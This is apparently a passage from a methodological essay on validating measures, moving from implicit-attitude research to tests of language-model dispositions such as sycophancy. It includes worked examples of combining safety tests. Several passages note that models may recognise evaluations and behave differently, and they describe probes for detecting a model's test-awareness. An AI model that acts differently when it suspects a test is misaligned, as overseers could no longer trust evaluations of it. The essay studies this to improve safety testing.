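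The correlation of .21 between self-reports and probes of different dispositions is easier to overlook. A researcher without behavioural tests might take the correlation of .45 between a self-report and its probe as good evidence that both are valid. But .21 of that .45 comes from the tendency to endorse statements, which affects both methods. Self-reports agree better with the probes than with the trained degree.

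With 64 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .21 runs from −.04 to .43, so the study could easily miss this problem in any one cell. Training two models for each combination would narrow the interval to between .04 and .37. Averaging the six correlations of this type would also help.

### What known training adds and where it may mislead

Research on people has no equivalent of the last three rows, because no one knows a person's true attitude. In the invented example, the three methods have nearly the same reliability, but the trained degree accounts for 16% of the variance in self-reports, 64% in behaviour and 36% in the probes. Researchers can calculate these figures without a factor model. They can also make sure that the dispositions are unrelated and that the models vary equally on each, which no one can do with a sample of students.

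But the trained degree is a good standard only if training produced the intended disposition. Donnelly and colleagues wanted their symbol to mark any prompt that the model treated as a test. It appeared on 99.7% of multiple-choice knowledge questions but only 5% of the harmful requests in a safety test. It correlated positively with the original model's remarks about exam-style questions (a rank correlation of .42) but slightly negatively with its remarks about the purpose of a request (−.09). Just before the model began to reason, the best of the ten probes had a median AUROC of only .66 across four datasets. This low score may partly reflect a flaw in the symbol, since a probe that correctly detected suspicion about a request's purpose would have been marked wrong.

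The training examples also favour behavioural tests. Because they are examples of behaviour, a behavioural test that resembles them will agree with the trained degree for much the same reason that two versions of a questionnaire agree. If the researchers instead trained the models on documents describing the disposition, as Donnelly and colleagues did in their first stage, self-reports might have the advantage because the models could repeat the descriptions.

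Dispositions that arise unplanned are likely to vary less than those researchers train in on purpose. Suppose ordinary models vary half as much in sycophancy as the 64 trained models, and everything else in the example stays the same. The correlation between sycophancy and self-reports then falls from .40 to about .21, and the correlation between self-reports and behaviour falls from .32 to about .12. Jhaveri and colleagues found a similar difference in earlier work they reviewed. Steering a model's emotional states had large effects on its behaviour, while the states that arose in ordinary conversations were weaker and less consistent.

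Unplanned dispositions may also be harder to separate. Companies train a chatbot on many goals at once, so a sycophantic model may also be cautious and wordy because the same training encouraged all three. The correlation of .49 between two self-reports could then reflect a real relationship between the dispositions, and researchers would again have to infer method variance from the pattern of correlations.

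Probe scores are also hard to compare between unrelated models. In the proposed study, one probe works for all 64 models because they started as the same model and their activations still have roughly the same meaning. Models from different companies have different numbers of layers and activations, so each needs its own probe, and a score of 3 in one isn't comparable to a score of 3 in another. Standardising the scores within each model, as Martorell and Bianchi did, lets researchers compare conversations but removes the differences between models. To compare sycophancy between companies' models, researchers would need a common scale. For example, they could have every model read the same texts and express its score relative to its scores for clearly sycophantic and clearly independent answers.

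## Telling the explanations for disagreement apart

A low correlation between two measures of the same trait isn't enough to explain why they disagree. Campbell and Fiske end their paper with three possible explanations: neither method measures the trait, only one of them does, or the trait is not a "functional unity". In the third case, there is no general tendency to measure, only separate tendencies that depend on each test.

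A method that fails to measure its intended trait may still measure another one. In a 1955 study, Edgar Borgatta had 125 people invent dialogue for pictures of groups, and also observed them in real groups. People whose characters often gave opinions were themselves more likely to disagree with others, with correlations of .26 in free interaction and .53 in role playing. How often the characters disagreed was less correlated with people's own disagreement (.19 and .23). Campbell and Fiske say that such correlations could count as evidence of validity if a theory explained why the two behaviours should go together.

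Later research suggests four more explanations: random error, too little variation among the people or models in the sample, tests that present different objects to evaluate, and a change of context between tests. For each explanation, the table gives a prediction, a way to test it, and a case where the explanation seems to apply.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
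| Random error | At least one test agrees poorly with itself | Add trials, or correct for unreliability | Priming while students memorised faces |
| Too little variation | A clear average preference, but weak correlations between people's scores | Add people or models that differ more | Flowers and insects |
| Neither method works | Neither test predicts what the trait should affect | Compare both with outside evidence, such as friends' ratings | Implicit self-esteem tasks |
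| One method fails | One test agrees with further methods and the other doesn't | Add a third, quite different method | Language models' self-reported guardedness |
| The trait is not a unit | Each test predicts different outcomes | Measure several outcomes for each test | Friendliness in words and in manner |
| Different objects | Agreement rises when both tests present the same object | Change the object and nothing else | Faces and group labels |
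| Changed context | Agreement is higher in a shared context | Give both tests in the same context, then in different ones | Sycophancy after a questionnaire in the same conversation |

More than one explanation can be true of the same pair of tests, and some are much harder to separate than the table suggests.

### Random error or real change

For a single person, random error can be very large. Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, reanalysed Bar-Anan and Nosek's data. They drew 2,000 random samples from each participant's responses to see how much that person's score varied. Project Implicit used to describe a race IAT score of .35 as "moderate" bias, but the 95% confidence interval around that score runs from .02 to .68. On that estimate, two scores from someone whose attitude hadn't changed could differ by as much as .47. That is enough to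 separate "moderate" bias from none, so random error alone may explain why two tests of one person disagree.

More trials reduce this kind of error, but a score can be consistent within one sitting and still differ a month later. Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski, in *Understanding Implicit Bias*, compare the problem to a lower reading on a bathroom scale. The person may have lost weight or be at a much higher altitude, or the scale may be broken. Most researchers on prejudice have explained unstable scores in the first way, as changes in people's associations. Keith Payne emphasises the situation, and critics blame the instrument.

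Brownstein and colleagues favour a combination of the first two explanations. They point out that heart rate also varies from hour to hour, but doctors can still learn something lasting about a patient by measuring it at rest. Their main evidence is a 2008 experiment by Gschwendner and colleagues, in which German participants took an IAT on German and Turkish faces twice, two weeks apart. The two sets of scores correlated at .72 for participants whose screen also showed a picture of a mosque, but at only .29 for those shown a garden.

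Adding a picture wouldn't fix a faulty measure, so this result suggests that context matters. However, it comes from one experiment, which Brownstein and colleagues say needs replication. The mosque may also have changed which attitude the test measured. If participants reacted to Islam instead of to Turkish people, the correlation could be higher only because their attitudes to Islam were more stable.

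Changes over time also can't explain why two tasks disagree within the same session, as they did in Cunningham and colleagues' study. Someone defending that explanation could answer that each task creates its own context. To test this, researchers have to change one feature of a task at a time, as Payne and colleagues did when they matched the structure of direct and indirect ratings.

### Tests that fail and people who hardly differ

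*Whether implicit attitudes exist is one question* (Sripada, 2022) compares the IAT with the Stroop task, an example of the reliability paradox. Nearly everyone takes longer to name a word's ink colour when the word names a different colour than when it names the same one, but the size of this difference doesn't rank people reliably. Psychologists haven't concluded from this that reading isn't automatic.

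There are two main explanations for the poor Stroop scores. One is that people barely differ in the size of the effect. The other is that subtracting one time from the other removes some of the difference between people that the researcher wants to measure. The subtraction assumes that people have to suppress an automatic response only when the word and the ink conflict, but they may use the same mental control in both conditions. Sripada prefers the second explanation for the Stroop task but the first for the IAT. Reading "doctor" helps people recognise "nurse", and psychologists think it does so about equally for everyone who grew up with the language. Similarly, people in one culture may absorb much the same associations with stigmatised groups.

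On this view, automatic associations exist even though the IAT measures differences between people badly. The argument holds only if the average IAT effect comes from a negative association, not merely from one group being less familiar or standing out more. Sripada considers those alternatives but thinks they face serious problems.

But uniformity has trouble explaining why people's IAT scores differ consistently within a session. If racial associations hardly vary, most of those consistent differences must come from something else, such as skill at the task. So this defence of implicit attitudes supports Schimmack's view that much of the variation in individual scores is method variance.

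Sripada takes the better performance of regional averages as some support for uniformity. According to Brownstein and colleagues, US states' average race bias correlates at .76 from one year to the next. But averaging over many people also removes random error, so regional averages would be stable under either explanation. A better test would give two indirect measures to individuals from cultures that clearly differ in the attitude. If uniformity is the problem, the measures should agree better in the mixed sample and also be more reliable. This test would work only if the gap in scores between cultures came from the attitude, since groups can also differ in how fast they respond.

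### Several traits or several objects

If two reliable tests still disagree when the people tested differ enough from one another and the context is the same, one test may be invalid, the tests may measure separate traits, or people may be evaluating different things on each test. All three can produce the same low correlation, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

If the tests measure separate traits, each should predict something that the other doesn't. Dovidio and colleagues found this pattern in a small sample, but the later meta-analyses support at most half of it. Tasks measuring implicit self-esteem predicted too little to support dividing it into several traits.

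It is easier to test whether measures disagree because they assess attitudes toward different objects, as the comparison of faces with group labels showed. Comparing an IAT with a priming task is less informative. *Teachers' Implicit Attitudes Toward Students From Different Social Groups*, a meta-analysis of 34 studies, found that the average bias may depend on which of the two tasks researchers use. It mentions the IAT's reliance on categories as a possible reason, but differences in the tasks' instructions, timing and scoring could also explain the result.

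Indirect measures may also not be a natural group. *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* argues that they vary widely in how automatic the responses are and in what kind of knowledge people use. It also warns against confusing a measure with what it is supposed to measure. If two measures are alike only in that neither asks about the attitude directly, there may be no more reason to expect them to agree with each other than to expect an indirect measure to agree with a questionnaire.

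### How language models differ from people

Some of these explanations are much easier to test in language models than in people. Researchers can repeat a questionnaire in new conversations until the scores contain almost no random error. Contreras did this and still found almost no agreement between self-reports and people's ratings of the models' behaviour. Researchers can also avoid having too little variation between models by training them to differ in a disposition.

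For some dispositions, behaviour is also a better standard for models than it is for people. Psychologists treat a person's attitude as something that underlies many different acts, and no single act settles what it is. But if sycophancy just means how often a model gives in, its behaviour over many conversations is what the researcher wants to measure, and a self-report that gives a different rate is wrong. Those conversations still have to be realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and then the behavioural test could be the faulty measure.

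### When agreement misleads

Two tests can agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose 10% of models have a dangerous disposition. Each of two tests detects it in 80% of the models that have it (the hit rate) and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't (the false-alarm rate).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have the disposition. The first test is positive for 80 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900, so a model that tests positive has a probability of 80/170, or 47%, of having the disposition. If the second test's errors are independent of the first's, it is positive again for 64 of the 80 and for 9 of the 90, and a model that is positive on both tests has a probability of 64/73, or 88%. But if the second test always repeats the first test's result, the probability stays at 47%.

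The table also includes a case between these extremes, in which the second test repeats the first half the time and is otherwise independent.

| Results | Independent errors | Second test repeats the first half the time | Second test always repeats the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 88% | 59% | 47% |
| One positive, one negative | 16% | 16% | Impossible |
| Both negative | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.4% |

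If the errors are independent, one positive and one negative result leave 16 models with the disposition and 81 without it, whichever result comes first, so 16% have it. This is higher than the original 10% because the positive result raises the odds more than the negative one lowers them. In these tests, a positive result multiplies the odds of the disposition by .80/.10, or 8, and a negative one multiplies them by .20/.90, or about .22, so together they raise the odds by a factor of about 1.8. A lower hit rate or fewer false alarms would change that factor.

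Two different kinds of test, such as self-reports and AI judges, can still share errors. Researchers can check by giving both tests to models known to lack the disposition. If each test has a 10% false positive rate, both should be positive for about 1% of these models when their errors are independent, 5.5% when the second test repeats the first's result half the time, and 10% when it always does. For people, the nearest equivalent is the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

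Agreement between measures may also be real but not specific to the trait they are meant to measure. In a 1956 study of 166 people that Campbell and Fiske discuss, peers' ratings of a person's intelligence correlated at .46 with an objective measure of intelligence, but also at .46 with an objective measure of effort. The first correlation is therefore not good evidence that the ratings measured intelligence in particular. The two objective measures correlated at only .10, so the overlap between them can't explain why the ratings correlated equally with both. Peers may have rated people who did well as intelligent.

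### Why no simple rule combines the scores

Averaging the scores of tests that disagree works well against random error. If two tests each correlate at .80 with a trait and have independent errors, the average of their standardised scores will correlate at about .88 with the trait. If the errors are identical, the average is no better than either test. If the second test is unrelated to both the trait and the first test, averaging lowers the correlation to about .57. A researcher therefore has to know why the tests disagree before averaging them.

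Averaging can also hide a real distinction. In Dovidio and colleagues' study, an average of the questionnaire and the priming score would have correlated at about .33 with bias in words and .32 with bias in manner, compared with .40 and .41 for the better predictor of each. The average would have predicted both outcomes reasonably well, but nobody could have used it to identify which students were friendly in words and cold in manner.

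In safety testing, believing whichever test gives the most alarming result can produce many false positives. With the two independent tests described above, that rule would flag 96 of the 100 models with the disposition but also 171 of the 900 without it, so only 36% of the flagged models would have the disposition. With five such tests, it would flag about 369 of the 900, making a flag even less reliable. Requiring both tests to be positive in the two-test case would flag only 9 of the 900 but miss 36 of the 100 models with the disposition.

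The alarming rule makes sense as a first screen when missing a dangerous model would be very harmful and investigating further takes little effort. These conditions justify investigating the model, but they aren't evidence that it has the disposition. How much a result should change someone's belief depends on the test's hit and false-alarm rates and on how much its errors overlap with those of the other tests.

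### Triangulation and what makes a test valid

Researchers often call using several methods to answer one question triangulation. Campbell and Fiske compare it to seeing with two eyes. A specially distorted room can look normal through one eye from a fixed point, because countless differently shaped rooms would produce the same image. A second viewpoint rules out most of those shapes. The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea in a 1981 volume honouring Campbell, arguing that we have better reason to think something is real, and not an artefact of one method, when we can detect it in several independent ways. He also warned that methods may appear independent when they are not.

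Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016), in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, defend relying on agreement among several methods when researchers don't know which one to trust. Their example is W. E. B. Du Bois's study of the incomes of Black households in Philadelphia in the 1890s. Du Bois had four methods, including asking families directly, estimating income from their occupations and judging from the appearance of their homes. He doubted them all, so he relied on agreement among at least three.

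In one version of their model, there are three methods and four possible income brackets. One method always gives the correct bracket and the others guess at random, but the researcher doesn't know which is which. They choose the answer that the most methods give, and pick at random if there is a tie. There are three possibilities:

- At least one of the guesses is correct, so the correct answer wins. This happens in 7 of 16 cases.
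- Both guesses agree on the same wrong answer, which wins. This happens in 3 of 16 cases.
- All three answers differ, and the researcher picks the correct one a third of the time. This happens in 6 of 16 cases and adds 2 correct answers.

The researcher is therefore right in 9 of 16 cases. Someone who used only one method, picked at random, would be right in 8 of 16. Heesen and colleagues prove that combining the methods is better whenever there is one good method and at least two that guess. A researcher who knew which method was good should use only that one.

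The advantage is small here, and it depends on the two bad methods guessing independently. When they make the same guess, they outvote the good method, and the researcher is right only a quarter of the time. If the second method copies the first in more than one case in five, combining all three is worse than choosing one at random. Heesen and colleagues leave open how much shared error it would take to undermine their general result. They suggest counting methods that almost always give the same answer as one.

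Other philosophers are more sceptical. Jacob Stegenga objects that defenders of triangulation choose examples in which the methods agreed, although disagreement is common. The voting model does cover disagreement, but only by making the researcher guess. Trpin's *Against methodological gambling* argues that the researcher should withhold judgement instead. This is attractive because, in the example, the researcher is right in 7 of 10 cases when at least two methods agree, but in only 1 of 3 when all three differ.

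The voting model also assumes that every method measures the same thing. Du Bois could safely assume this, because a household has one income whether he asked the family or looked at their furniture. Psychologists disagree about whether it is true of the IAT and evaluative priming. If one task measures reactions to a racial category and the other measures reactions to individuals, there is no single correct answer to vote on.

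The psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed in 2004 that a test is a valid measure of a trait if the trait exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations between tests are not part of this definition and are only indirect evidence of validity, since they can rise because both tests draw on the same skill, or fall because the people sampled are too alike.

This account makes experiments especially important, because changing the trait should change the scores. But it is hard to change a person's attitude without changing anything else. A 2019 meta-analysis by Forscher and colleagues found that training could change scores on indirect measures without an overall effect on behaviour. In *How should we think about implicit measures and their empirical "anomalies"?* (2022), Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva reply that an indirect score has several causes,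 and the training may have changed one that doesn't matter for behaviour. This is possible, but it also makes a change in the score poor evidence of a change in the attitude.

Researchers can intervene directly on a language model by training it or by steering it along a probe's direction. If the model's ratings then change, the direction has a causal effect on them. That doesn't establish that the direction represents, for example, happiness, because it might also represent a cheerful style of writing. Borsboom's definition requires the ratings to be caused by the trait they are meant to measure, which an experiment on a badly chosen direction can't establish.

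### Two verdicts on indirect measures of attitudes

Philosophers and psychologists have drawn opposite conclusions about these tests from much of the same evidence. Machery (2021), in *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research*, is pessimistic about the tests' validity and reliability, how well they predict behaviour, and whether what they measure influences behaviour. "Anomaly" is the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for a result that a scientific framework can't easily accommodate. One of the anomalies, in Sripada's summary of the argument, is that different indirect measures don't agree well. Machery thinks 30 years should have been long enough to resolve such basic problems.

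Brownstein and colleagues reply that critics expect too much. Scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at only about .24 with first-year grades, and IQ correlates at .2 to .3 with income. They also argue that an average correlation hides the conditions under which indirect measures work. Cameron and colleagues' meta-analysis of 167 priming studies found an average correlation with behaviour of .28. The correlation was about .40 where psychological theories predicted a strong relationship, for instance when people had little chance to deliberate, and almost zero where the theories predicted none.

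That pattern is better evidence for the measures than the average is, but Dai and Albarracín point out in *It's time to do more research on the attitude–behavior relation* that many of the outcomes were judgments or intentions rather than behaviour. Cameron and colleagues compared conditions within studies using 11 reports, only five of which measured behaviour.

In a later reply, Gawronski and colleagues agree with Machery that there is no good evidence for separate, unconscious attitudes behind indirect scores. But they say the anomalies are a problem only for people who believe in such attitudes or expect the scores to reveal lasting traits. They think indirect measures capture whatever information is active in someone's mind at the time, so scores should change with the situation and predict later behaviour poorly.

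This is a reasonable defence against the charge that unstable scores are meaningless. It works less well for behaviour because, as Dai and Albarracín note, most studies measured the behaviour in the same session as the attitude. Another explanation, from Gawronski and colleagues, is that researchers often observe spontaneous behaviour only once, which makes it a very noisy outcome. Observing the same people on many occasions would test this explanation, which would fail if indirect measures still predicted spontaneous behaviour no better than deliberate behaviour.

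Dai and Albarracín also argue that a correlation can't conclusively defend these measures, whether it is strong or weak. They propose looking for a more specific pattern, in which an indirect measure predicts behaviour better than a questionnaire alone when people try to hide an attitude, and about as well as a questionnaire when they have nothing to hide. They conclude that there are too few studies of actual behaviour to tell whether this pattern exists.

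The defence of indirect measures is weakest on their disagreement with each other. In a 2018 draft of their paper, Brownstein and colleagues argue that the faults of some tasks don't threaten the whole field, because the strengths of others compensate for them. If the tasks measured the same thing, the IAT's high internal consistency could make up for the noise in priming, but a reliable measure of one thing can't compensate for an unreliable measure of another. Saying that both tasks measure a passing state doesn't explain why they disagree, because two measures of the same state should agree when people take them minutes apart.
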